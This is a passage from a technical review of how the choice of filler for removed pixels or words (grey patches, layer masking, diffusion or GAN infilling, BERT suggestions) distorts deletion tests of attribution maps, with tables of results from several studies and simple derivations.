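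Jain and colleagues then checked how this affects a deletion test. They removed the patches ranked highest by LIME maps of the model itself, of a second copy trained from a different random start, and of the other architecture, and by a random map. On the transformer, predictions changed fastest with the model's own map and next fastest with the second copy's map, while few changed with the ResNet's map or the random one. On the ResNet, predictions changed at about the same rate with all four maps.

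The ResNet's maps and random maps may have scored equally because the test can't distinguish them, which would make it useless. But LIME had also used blacked-out patches to make the ResNet's maps, so the maps themselves may have been no better than random, in which case the equal scores were correct. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, its own map scored better than a random one. Retraining changed both the maps and the test, however, so this result doesn't show which had caused the equal scores.

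### When a random order beats a sensible one

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) provide cleaner evidence in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, because they took their removal order from the Salient ImageNet dataset rather than from a map made with black patches. The dataset scores how important each pixel is for recognising the photo's class.

They also propose layer masking, which lets a convolutional network process only what is left of an image, without filling in the removed regions. At every layer, it blanks the positions that depend only on removed pixels. It also pads the edge of the visible region with averages of neighbouring values, since the network's filters would otherwise react to a sharp border.

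The numbers below are areas under the curve of a ResNet-50's accuracy against the amount of each image removed. Superpixels are irregular segments that follow the colours and edges in an image.

| Filler | Squares, random order | Squares, most salient first | Superpixels, random order | Superpixels, most salient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.347 | 0.200 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.418 | 0.234 |
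| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.542 | 0.294 |

In a deletion test, a smaller area under the curve is better. With grey squares, the random order would score 0.240 and the salient order 0.374, so the random order would win, which is plainly wrong. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most salient squares form a connected block that doesn't. The salient order scores better than the random one with layer masking, and also with superpixels, whichever of the three fillers is used.

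This supports the suspicion of Cohen and colleagues that SmoothGrad's scattered maps score too well with conventional fillers. It also gives a rough idea of the size of the distortion. With squares in random order, switching from grey to layer masking raises the area by 0.34, although both remove exactly the same pixels. With superpixels the difference is only 0.12. (These are estimates, because layer masking isn't perfectly neutral either. It still pads the edges, and the network never learned from images with holes.)

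### Scoring a filler by random removal

Blücher and colleagues use random removal to score the filler itself. Their R-OMS score, short for reference-out-of-model-scope, is the ordinary deletion AUC averaged over random removal orders $\pi$:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{AUC}(\pi)\big]$$

The curve shows the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original image. A filler scores higher if it keeps this probability higher as the same patches are removed, and Blücher and colleagues treat higher-scoring fillers as more reliable.

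Tracking the original class matters because a model can be confident in the wrong class. A common check for strange inputs uses the highest probability of any class, on the assumption that models are unsure about unfamiliar images. A photo full of grey squares would pass this check if the classifier were 80% sure that it showed a checkerboard. R-OMS would be low, since the probability of the original class would have fallen sharply.

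The experiments used five imputers: the dataset mean, patches from random training images, the classical inpainting algorithm, the diffusion model, and a constant colour drawn at random from the image. Blücher and colleagues call the last one the histogram imputer.

Blücher and colleagues also varied the model and the number and shape of the patches. To see which choice affects the R-OMS score most, they changed one at a time, measured the spread in scores, and summarised the spreads across their set-ups.

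| Choice | Options in the study | Spread in R-OMS |
|---|---|---|
| Imputer | the five above | 0.188 |
| Number of patches | 10 to 500 | 0.074 |
| Model | two ResNet-50s and a vision transformer | 0.055 |
| Patch shape | squares, two kinds of superpixels, outlines of objects | 0.037 |

The imputer matters more than twice as much as anything else. Since R-OMS is also the AUC of a random map, changing the filler typically moves that baseline by almost 0.2. The AUCs of competing maps are often closer together than that. When Agarwal and Nguyen tested theirs, for example, the best map and a random one were only 0.09 apart. A deletion AUC from one paper therefore can't be compared with an AUC from another that used a different filler, and even within a paper it means little without the random baseline beside it. (Blücher and colleagues also propose a symmetric measure that cancels this baseline.)

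### Diffusion at the top, real patches near the bottom

The diffusion model had the highest score on both ResNets. This is consistent with its fills looking most like the training images, but a generator that restores the removed evidence would also score highly.

Training patches did badly, even though each one is a piece of a real photograph. Blücher and colleagues think the contradiction between old and new content distorts the model's prediction. If a bus window covers a dog's head, the image contains less evidence for "dog" and more for "bus". The class probabilities have to add up to one, so a higher probability for "bus" lowers the probability for "dog" further. Averaging over many different patches would dilute the effect of any single patch.

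This result is a problem for Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for this kind of filler, because the size of the drop depends on how the classifier handles mixtures it was never trained on.

For the vision transformer, Blücher and colleagues could also compare each imputer with token dropping, which adds no artificial content. The diffusion model's R-OMS score was very close to that of token dropping. Two different disturbances can lower a probability by the same amount, so the team also compared the transformer's internal features for the remaining patches. With both methods, these features were about equally similar to those of the complete image.

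The paper describes this result as unexpected, because filling a region with generated content is very different from leaving it out. The result is the paper's best evidence that diffusion filling is a natural way to remove a region. There is no equivalent check for the ResNets, which can't drop patches, even though the choice of filler is most worrying for those models.

### The same filler on a differently trained model

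Distortion depends on the model as well as the filler. The two ResNet-50s in the study have the same architecture, but one had standard training and the other a modern recipe with heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). With mean filling, the standard network's R-OMS score was low, as the look of the images would suggest. The augmented network kept predicting the correct class with confidence even when mean-coloured patches covered most of the photo. Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore flat patches and use the rest of the image.

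A person couldn't have predicted this from the masked photos, which look equally strange whichever network processes them. Judging a filler by eye is therefore a poor way to decide whether it suits a particular model.

The average of 0.055 for the choice of model probably understates how much training matters for users of simple fillers. It comes from five set-ups, three of which used the diffusion model or the inpainting algorithm. Only one used mean filling and none used the histogram imputer, the two fillers for which the ResNets differed clearly.

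Balasubramanian and Feizi likewise found that a ResNet-50 trained with augmentations that include grey patches lost far less accuracy when grey squares covered the image. But it had not learned to ignore masking completely. When they cut objects out along their outlines, the network could still recognise some classes, such as sunglasses, from the shape of the hole.

Simple fillers can also distort the predictions of vision transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a transformer trained to find tumours in brain scans. Its prediction for one scan changed from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across scans when the researchers avoided covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

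They measure the bias by how far the mix of predicted classes moves when features are missing:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{class shares on masked inputs}\;\big\|\;\text{class shares on clean inputs}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model labels half of the clean scans "healthy" and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

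This measure has a flaw at high removal rates. Suppose 60% of scans contain a tumor and the tester covers each scan completely. The best guess is then "tumor" every time, so even an ideal classifier's predictions would shift from 60% tumor and 40% no tumor to 100% tumor. Sridhar and colleagues average over removal rates up to 15 of 16 patches, so part of the shift they record is sensible guessing from little evidence.

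On one of the three image datasets, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with the mean colour. Masking the transformer's attention, which should be close to ideal if the ImageNet results carry over, only reduced it to 0.150. On two of three tabular datasets, a decision-tree model became more biased when it used its built-in support for missing values. So even a model that accepts incomplete input may not handle the gaps neutrally.

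Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by passing the logits $z$ through a linear correction, $Wz + b$, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on clean ones. This lowered the bias to 0.009 on the same image dataset. They argue from such results that missingness bias is often superficial. If a simple adjustment of the outputs can recover the right class, the black patches have distorted the final scores without destroying the information behind them. A tester can apply the correction without retraining the model, but must fit it to the filler, and it works best with a separate version for each removal rate.

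### Small patches and large ones

Patch size affects simple and conditional imputers in opposite ways. Blücher and colleagues cut images into 10 to 500 patches, equivalent to squares about 71 to 10 pixels wide on a standard 224-pixel image. The mean, the histogram imputer and training patches all scored higher with a few large patches, while the diffusion model and the classical inpainting algorithm scored higher with many small ones.

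Conditional imputers have an easier task when the missing half of an image is scattered in small pieces, because every hole has visible pixels close by and the imputer only has to continue a bit of fur or grass. When the same amount is missing in a few large pieces, the imputer has to generate whole objects that fit the scene.

Simple fillers, by contrast, distort predictions more when the patches are small. Many small patches produce more edges and a more regular pattern, which leads the model to predict mazes and crosswords. Jain and colleagues tried squares from 14 to 56 pixels wide and found that the ResNet was biased at every size, but less so at the largest.

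Patch shape has a similar effect. When the patches followed the outlines of objects, the three simple imputers scored higher and the two conditional ones lower, so the choice of imputer mattered least for these patches. But the simple imputers' improvement may not be real, because a grey hole in the shape of a dog still suggests a dog, and this mask leakage also keeps the original class's probability high.

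These results support infilling most strongly for tests that remove many small squares from the images given to a conventionally trained convolutional network. The support is weakest when a test removes a few large regions and the model is a transformer or was trained with heavy augmentation, because grey distorts the predictions less and large regions are harder to infill.

### When masked words mislead

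Text classifiers have a similar problem. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. They ranked the tokens of each text with Integrated Gradients, replaced them one by one with the token for unknown words, and stopped when the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score, given below as a percentage, is one minus the average share of tokens replaced, so a model whose predictions change early scores high. If the predicted class never changes, all of the text's tokens count as replaced.

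To see whether the masked texts were unusual for the models, Crothers and colleagues measured how far their embeddings were from the average embedding of the original texts in each dataset. The distance grew with masking on every dataset. Movie reviews averaged about 12 tokens, and masking just two produced embeddings far outside the region that the original reviews occupied. Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, and masking two made little difference, but changing the prediction usually required masking most of the text.

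A classifier's output can change erratically as words are masked. One classifier gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 72%. Masking "The" and "and" as well, which left only "words", raised it to 95%. A deletion curve for this phrase falls and then rises, and the area under it depends heavily on how the model responds to a string of unknown-word tokens.

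Such responses differ between models that are otherwise equally good:

| Dataset | Model | F1 (accuracy measure) | Fidelity | Class never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% |
| Movie reviews | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% |
| Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. This may not mean that BERT is easier to explain, because about 91% of the comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. RoBERTa's more stable predictions are arguably the better behaviour, but they lower its fidelity score. Crothers and colleagues therefore advise against using such scores to compare models, but accept them for comparing explanations of a single model.

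They attribute the differences to masked texts leaving the training distribution, where each model behaves in its own way. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's embeddings moved less than BERT's, which fits with its predicted class changing less often. On tweets about climate change, RoBERTa's embeddings also moved less (0.34 against 0.46 with half the average length masked), yet its fidelity was higher, 72.2 against 67.8. How far the embeddings move therefore doesn't predict fidelity by itself. Some movement is also unavoidable, since any text that loses its main words should have a different embedding.

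Masking every word shows the distortion more clearly. With no words left, a classifier can do no better than guess the most common class, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found that ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa models did worse than that. Lost evidence can't explain the shortfall, so the mask tokens themselves must have affected the predictions. Pretraining masks only about 15% of positions, and RoBERTa may lose its ability to handle the mask token during fine-tuning. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of the fine-tuning examples, with no loss of performance on complete texts across 16 datasets.

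## Whether infilling puts the removed information back

Infilling usually distorts a classifier's predictions less than grey squares do, but a deletion test also requires the removed evidence to stay removed. In the husky example, the generator restores the evidence by filling the deleted area with more snow. Infilling restores more evidence when the remaining features predict the missing ones better, as a model with two inputs can show.

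### Removing one of two related features

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, equally often, and agree 95% of the time. The model's output is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Janzing and colleagues used this model with features that always agree, but correlated features in real data sometimes differ.

The table gives the average fall in the output for three imputers.

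| Removed | Zero filling | Marginal draw | Conditional draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zero filling sets $x_1$ to 0, so the output drops to 0. A marginal draw sets $x_1$ to 1 in 50% of cases, so the average output is 0.5. A conditional draw is conditioned on $x_2 = 1$, so it sets $x_1$ to 1 in 95% of cases, and the average output falls only to 0.95.

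All three numbers for $x_1$ are correct, but they measure different things. The fall of 1 compares the input with one particular alternative, in which $x_1$ is 0. It depends heavily on the choice of 0. For the input (0, 0), zero filling would change nothing, and $x_1$ would look irrelevant. The fall of 0.5 compares the actual value of $x_1$ with a typical one while $x_2$ stays the same. This comes closest to measuring what the model uses. The fall of 0.05 is how much someone would lower their estimate of the output if they could still see $x_2$ but no longer see $x_1$.

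When the tester removes both features, the conditional imputer has nothing left to condition on, so it draws from the same distribution as the marginal imputer. The conditional imputer's difference from zero filling shrinks from 0.95 to 0.5. Infilling therefore restores the most information when the tester removes a feature but leaves others that predict it, such as neighbouring pixels or the rest of a phrase.

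This can also change which map wins. Suppose the model has eight more inputs, all unrelated to $x_1$ and $x_2$ and with no effect on the output. The AUCs of three possible maps are then as follows, with lower being better:

| Order of removal | Marginal draw | Conditional draw |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, the other eight | 0.545 | 0.586 |
| $x_1$, the other eight, $x_2$ | 0.545 | 0.914 |
| $x_2$, $x_1$, the other eight | 0.591 | 0.591 |

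The maps in the top two rows are equally right about the model, since both put the only feature it uses first. The marginal imputer gives them the same score. With the conditional imputer, the map that leaves $x_2$ until last gets by far the worst score, because the imputer can use $x_2$ to restore $x_1$ for nine steps. Even the map that starts with $x_2$, which the model ignores, scores better. A test with conditional filling therefore rewards maps that rank all the clues to an important feature highly, whether or not the model uses those clues. In photographs, this should favour maps that highlight whole regions over maps that pick out isolated pixels, since a generator can easily fill isolated holes from their surroundings.

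### An upper limit on the fall

The same reasoning applies to any model whose output lies between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the imputer draws the original value of the removed feature. Whenever it does, the model receives the original input and returns $f(x)$. Let $m$ be the average output the rest of the time. The expected fall is

$$f(x) - \big[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,m\big] = (1-p)\big(f(x) - m\big) \le 1-p.$$

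In the two-feature example, the drop from removing $x_1$ equals this limit with every imputer, since $p$ is 0 for zero filling, 0.5 for the marginal draw and 0.95 for the conditional draw. The limit doesn't depend on the model, so if a generator gives the original value a probability of 0.99, removing that feature can't lower the expected output by more than 0.01.

Pham and colleagues give an example in which the limit is very low. The text is a pair of sentences, "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and "A group of people prepare cars for racing", and the correct label is "contradiction". When only "hot" is hidden, BERT gives that word a probability of 0.9997, so hiding it can lower the classifier's output by at most 0.0003. The limits for "air" and "balloons", each hidden alone, are 0.0123 and 0.0372.

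Pham and colleagues scored these words with input marginalization, which averages over the replacements BERT suggests. All three scores were near zero and stayed there in all three runs with a randomised classifier. The near-zero score for "hot" is therefore no evidence that the original classifier ignored the word, because a classifier that relied on it would have produced almost the same score. Across the SST-2 movie reviews, randomising the last layer changed a word's score by an average of 0.31 with input marginalization and 0.46 when words were dropped instead.

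The limit applies to probabilities, however, while input marginalization measures the fall in log-odds, which exaggerates differences near 0 and 1. If the classifier's probability falls by 0.0003 from 0.999, the change in log-odds is

$$\log_2\frac{0.999}{0.001} - \log_2\frac{0.9987}{0.0013} \approx 0.38 \text{ bits}.$$

The same fall from 0.6 would be only about 0.002 bits. A fall of 0.38 bits is small compared with the score of about 5 that "intriguing" gets in one of the paper's movie reviews, but the fall grows as the classifier approaches certainty. Pham and colleagues apply the limit directly to the attribution scores, which is unsafe when the classifier is nearly certain.

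When Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time, BERT's top suggestion was the original word 49% of the time in movie reviews, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. BERT's average probability for these correct guesses was between 0.81 and 0.86, so hiding such a word can lower the classifier's probability by at most 0.14 to 0.19 on average. In a deletion test that uses BERT's most likely suggestion, a correct guess leaves the text unchanged.

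BERT correctly guessed 41% and 43% of the words that people had marked as important in the two datasets with short texts. In MultiRC it guessed 69%, probably because the longer texts provide more context. This may explain why input marginalization missed so many important words in MultiRC, where it highlighted only 6% of the tokens. Maps made by dropping words highlighted 27%, and people marked 16%.

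The limit loosens as the tester removes more words, because $p$ is then the probability of getting all of them right. If BERT could guess each of ten missing words with probability 0.8, given the ones it had already filled in, it would restore all ten with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, and the output could fall by as much as 0.89. In the balloon example, hiding the whole phrase would leave "A group of people prepare … for takeoff", where "planes" would fit just as well. Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for phrases than for single words. In a deletion test, restoration is therefore most likely to hide a feature's importance in the first few steps, when a good map should produce the steepest fall in the output.

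One possible remedy is to prevent the generator from returning the original value. Pham and colleagues consider leaving the original word out of the average but point out that the other words may have almost no probability. For "hot", BERT's second most probable word is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. "Compressed air balloons" is the kind of strange input that infilling is supposed to avoid. In the two-feature example, the remedy would always set $x_1$ to 0, which is the same as zero filling.

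The limit has to be looser for photographs, because a generator almost never reproduces the exact pixels. Let $q$ be the probability that the fill leaves the output within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The expected fall is then at most $q\varepsilon + (1-q)$. If nine out of ten generated dog's heads leave the output within 0.02 of its original value, the expected fall is at most 0.118, even if none of them looks like the original head. Unlike $p$, which depends only on the generator, $q$ also depends on the classifier, so a high $q$ may mean either that the generator has restored the evidence or that the region never mattered to the classifier.

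### What the shape of the hole gives away

A constant can't restore a feature by inferring it, but it leaves a clearly visible hole, and the shape of the hole may reveal the class. Rong and colleagues analyse this mask leakage using mutual information. $I(A; B)$ is the number of bits that $A$ reveals about $B$, and a condition after a vertical bar means that one already knows the condition. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask showing which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the filled image. One can add up what the image and the mask together reveal about the class by starting with either of them:

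$$I(C; x') + I(C; M \mid x') = I(C; M) + I(C; x' \mid M)$$

Rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

$$I(x'; C) = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The left side is the class information in the filled image, which determines how accurately a classifier could label it. The test should measure only the feature information, which is what the pixel values reveal about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The mask information is what the shape and position of the hole reveal about the class by themselves. The mitigator is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image, and it offsets some or all of the mask information. With a constant filler, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the mitigator is zero and none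 of the mask information is offset.

Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map highlights the object, and deleting the object leaves a grey patch in its place. A new classifier trained on these images can tell the class from the position of the patch. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map gets a very poor score. When the least relevant pixels are deleted first, leakage can also make a bad map look good. A map that ranks the top of the image as least relevant for one class and the bottom for the other would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

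To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The masks showed which pixels each attribution map had ranked highest, but not the pixels' values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete photographs. Masks can reveal the class because the attribution method used the whole photograph, and the pixels it selects may trace the object's shape.

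The 80% figure shows that mask leakage is a serious problem for tests that retrain the classifier. The derivation assumes retraining, because mutual information limits the accuracy of the best possible classifier. With two equally common classes, for instance, half a bit of information puts that classifier's accuracy between 75% and 89%. An ordinary deletion test uses the original classifier, which never learned which mask shapes go with which classes. It may still respond to a grey hole shaped like a dog, but the experiment with masks alone doesn't measure how strongly.

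### Filling the hole from its neighbours

If the leak comes from the mask being visible, a less visible filler should reduce it. Ideally, the filled image would reveal nothing about the mask. Rong and colleagues tried to get closer to this with noisy linear imputation, which their ROAD test uses to interpolate removed pixels from their neighbours. Direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 and diagonal neighbours 1/12, because diagonal neighbours are two steps away on the grid.

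The weighted average is usually a good guess, because the correlation between pixels in CIFAR-10 is 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, a network could learn to spot the filled pixels because they would be exact averages of their neighbours.

This hides the mask better than a constant does, but it also restores smooth content. Suppose an image has a vertical edge with a brightness of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. Two adjacent pixels are missing, $a$ on the dark side of the edge and $b$ on the bright side. Before adding noise, the method solves

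$$a = \frac{0.6 + b}{6} + \frac{2}{12}, \qquad b = \frac{2.4 + a}{6} + \frac{2}{12},$$

which gives $a \approx 0.37$ and $b \approx 0.63$. The edge is back in the right place, only softer. A constant grey of 0.5 would have erased it from both pixels.

An appendix by Rong and colleagues gives some idea of how much information different fillers restore. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 after they removed half of each image's pixels, chosen with the same SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. The original classifier's accuracy on complete images was 84.5%.

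| Order and classifier | Fixed value | Interpolation | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, original | 14.7 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| Least relevant first, original | 57.6 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| Most relevant first, retrained | 75.0 | 67.5 | 70.7 |

With GAN filling, the original classifier still gets two thirds of the images right when the half of the pixels that the map ranks highest is missing. The GAN may distort the images less than interpolation does, or it may restore the evidence. If less distortion were the only reason for its better result, it should do better in both removal orders. But it is 21 points ahead of interpolation when the most relevant pixels are missing and 3.5 points behind when the least relevant ones are. It has an advantage only when there is important content to restore, which suggests that restoration accounts for much of that advantage. This evidence comes from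 one map on very small images, though, and interpolation may do more damage to the detailed areas that such a map ranks highest.

After retraining, the fixed value gives the highest accuracy. This makes sense, because a filler that is given only the kept pixels and the mask can't add information about the class beyond what they already contain. In this strict sense, infilling never puts information back. It turns clues in the kept pixels into content that the original classifier can recognise. The fixed value leaves those clues and the shape of the mask intact, and a new classifier can learn to use both.

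The original classifier gets only 14.7% of the grey-filled images right, while a retrained one gets 75% right with the same pixels missing. The images evidently still contain plenty of information about the class. But 14.7% could still be a valid result for the deletion test, because the original classifier's accuracy should collapse if it relied on the missing half and never learned to use the remaining clues.

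### Two readings of the same score

Blücher and colleagues disagree with Picard and colleagues because of this ambiguity. Suppose a tester removes half the patches of a dog photo at random, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 when a diffusion model fills the gaps and 0.3 when they are grey. Blücher and colleagues, whose R-OMS score averages such probabilities, would consider diffusion the more reliable filler because the classifier can still use the remaining patches. Picard and colleagues measure removal by the fall in the logits, so they would conclude from the high output that diffusion had failed to remove the evidence.

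They also criticise the other study's choice of fillers, saying that none of them removes a lot of information. But Blücher and colleagues would probably consider such fillers the least reliable, since a filler that removes a lot by the logit measure should also get a low R-OMS score.

A bad filler can get an extreme score on either measure. One that copied the original pixels back into the holes would get an excellent R-OMS score without removing anything. One designed to suppress every class would get an excellent score on the logit measure but could stop the classifier from recognizing a dog in full view. Picard and colleagues guard against this by also measuring the distance to the training images, but a small distance and a high output still don't show whether the evidence comes from the fill or from the kept pixels. A good filler should produce the probability that the kept pixels justify.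 If that were 0.6 in the dog example, the grey filler would have distorted the prediction and the diffusion model would have restored some of the dog.

A vision transformer can process the kept patches without any filler, so its prediction on them can serve as a reference point. If the original class is more probable with infilling than with the missing patches dropped, the generator has probably added evidence for that class. If it is less probable, the filler has probably distorted the prediction or added evidence for something else. Blücher and colleagues found a close match between diffusion infilling and token dropping, which suggests that the diffusion model restored little of the removed information on average.

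This is the best available evidence against the worry that infilling restores the removed information, but it comes from random removal. A deletion test removes the patches that a map ranks highest, and restoring those would matter more. Misleading fills in some photos could also cancel out restoration in others when the results are averaged. Token dropping isn't a perfect reference either, since the transformer may also infer the missing content. In the two-feature example, a model trained to handle missing inputs might well return 0.95 when $x_1$ is absent, the same value the conditional imputer gives. The match may therefore only mean that the diffusion model and the transformer infer similar content.

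A more direct check would be to drop all the original patches and give the transformer only the generated ones. If it classifies them as a dog, the generator has restored evidence. If it doesn't, but still classifies the complete infilled image as a dog, the kept patches are probably responsible. As a control, the tester would also give the transformer only the original content of the same patches, to make sure that it was enough to identify a dog. The check could also help with a ResNet, which can't drop patches, because the tester can give both models the same fills. However, the transformer might not detect some evidence that the ResNet would use.

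## What the generator adds of its own

When a generator fills the holes, a deletion curve depends on two trained models, because the classifier scores images that the generator has completed. In the earlier harbour photo example, a quarter of the plausible fills show a hull, and the correct average for "ferry" is 0.35. A generator that puts a hull in half of its fills raises that average to 0.50. If the complete photo scored 0.8, the measured drop shrinks from 0.45 to 0.30, although the classifier and the attribution map are the same.

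For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, the size of this error has a limit:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f] - \mathbb{E}_p[f]\big| \;\le\; \max_A |q(A) - p(A)|$$

Here $q$ is the generator's distribution of fills, $p$ is the true conditional distribution, and $A$ is any set of fills. The right-hand side is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of fills under $q$ and $p$. In the harbour example this difference is 0.25, for hulls, and the error is 0.15. Nobody can compute the limit for real photographs, because $p$ is unknown, but it shows that the error is small for any classifier when $q$ is close to $p$.

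### How the errors get in

Natural-looking content inevitably corresponds to some class, so a generated fill can move the classifier's prediction towards that class. Blücher and colleagues call this natural image bias. In their illustration, a photo of a dog turns into a "duck". In a deletion test, the duck lowers the probability of "dog", and the test counts that drop in the attribution map's favour.

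They suggest averaging over several fills as a possible workaround. This helps if the duck appeared by chance, since a generator that draws from the correct distribution will produce other things in the other fills and the average will be correct. If the generator produces ducks too often, averaging more fills makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error.

Generators also learn which things often appear together. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier recognised the class "swing" more by the person riding it than by the swing, because most training photos of that class include a rider. If a deletion test removed the rider, a generator trained on the same photos would probably put one back, while a generator trained on photos of empty playgrounds might not. A map that correctly highlights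 the rider would then score poorly with the first generator and well with the second.

Generators may also struggle to produce rare or specialised content. Cohen and colleagues had to exclude about a third of ImageNet's classes as runners-up because Stable Diffusion couldn't reliably produce them. In medical scans, a generator that has seen few tumours would tend to fill any deleted region with healthy tissue. Deleting a tumour would then change the prediction, as it should, but the generator would almost never add a tumour to a healthy scan, so the test would treat scans with and without tumours differently.

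Language models favour common words. This is reasonable because common words are more probable, but it becomes a mistake when a model underestimates the probability of rare words. Suppose a classifier of hospital notes relies on the name of a rare drug. A general language model might replace the name with "medication" or "oxygen", while one trained on hospital notes might suggest similar drugs. The classifier could respond very differently to these replacements, much as the scores of "film" and "movie" changed when Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on reviews.

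### Changing only the generator

Yi and colleagues tested how much the choice of generator matters for an attribution method. Their method scores each small patch $x_r$ by its pointwise mutual information with the class:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus r})}$$

The numerator is the classifier's output for the complete image, and the denominator is its average output over several fills of the patch. A patch scores one bit if removing it halves the class probability, and its score is negative if removing it raises that probability.

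PatchSampler, a network trained on the ImageNet training photos, fills a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the 24 × 24 area around it. Maps made with PatchSampler had a lower, and so better, average deletion AUC than the same kind of map made with the conditional Gaussian that Zintgraf and colleagues used, the mean colour of the patch, noise, or black. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, PatchSampler's fills were also much closer to real photos than the Gaussian fills were.

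Yi and colleagues took the deletion AUC from Petsiuk and colleagues, who cover removed pixels with a constant grey. The test therefore doesn't favour PatchSampler by using its own fills. If anything, it should favour the maps made with flat colours. Yi and colleagues also reported that their method had the lowest AUC in a comparison with related methods, including methods that search for a mask, as FIDO does with its GAN. This comparison with a GAN is less direct, because FIDO differs from their method in much more than the generator, so a difference between the two can't be attributed to the GAN.

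The experiment is about making maps, but a deletion test also has to estimate the output without certain pixels. If changing the generator changes that estimate enough to reorder the patches in a map, it can also change the height of a deletion curve. The experiment doesn't show which generator a test should use, because it compares the generators using a test that fills deleted pixels with grey, and the reliability of that test is disputed.

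An appendix by Rong and colleagues shows their GAN adding content of its own in deletion tests on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. In one example with 30% of the pixels missing, the GAN gave a dog patterns on its body that weren't in the original. Once trained, the GAN took 35.0 seconds per explanation method, hardly longer than interpolation.

The table gives the original classifier's accuracy, in per cent, for maps from the SmoothGrad versions of two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients (IG) and Guided Backpropagation (GB).

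| Map and order | Removed | Fixed value | Interpolation | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, most relevant first | 70% | 11.5 | 36.9 | 60.7 |
| IG, most relevant first | 90% | 10.9 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| IG, least relevant first | 70% | 53.8 | 77.9 | 71.1 |
| IG, least relevant first | 90% | 46.7 | 56.7 | 33.0 |
| GB, most relevant first | 70% | 48.8 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| GB, most relevant first | 90% | 44.4 | 32.6 | 21.1 |
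| GB, least relevant first | 70% | 42.4 | 55.1 | 62.3 |
| GB, least relevant first | 90% | 37.1 | 35.7 | 24.6 |

With 70% of the pixels missing, the GAN does better than the fixed value in every case. With 90% missing, it does worse in three of the four cases. The kept pixels are identical across each row, so the differences must come from the fills. In the least-relevant-first test of the IG map, for example, the classifier gets 46.7% of the images right when a flat colour fills the missing pixels, but only 33.0% when the GAN fills them. A classifier retrained on GAN-filled images reaches 68.7%, so the images still contain plenty of evidence about the class. The GAN's additions apparently stop the original classifier from using it. Rong and colleagues mention artefacts at this removal rate and warn that they may distort the evaluation.

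A full deletion curve passes through this range, and an insertion curve with the same filler starts there. A modern diffusion model may fill mostly empty images better than this GAN did, but it still has to make up most of the content.

The way Rong and colleagues chose their GAN is also questionable for a deletion test. They kept the training settings whose fills were closest to the original pixels, and a generator that was perfect by that standard would put back exactly what the tester removed.

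### When the right answer is known

With simulated data, unlike photographs, one can choose the distribution in advance and calculate the correct average for any set of missing features.

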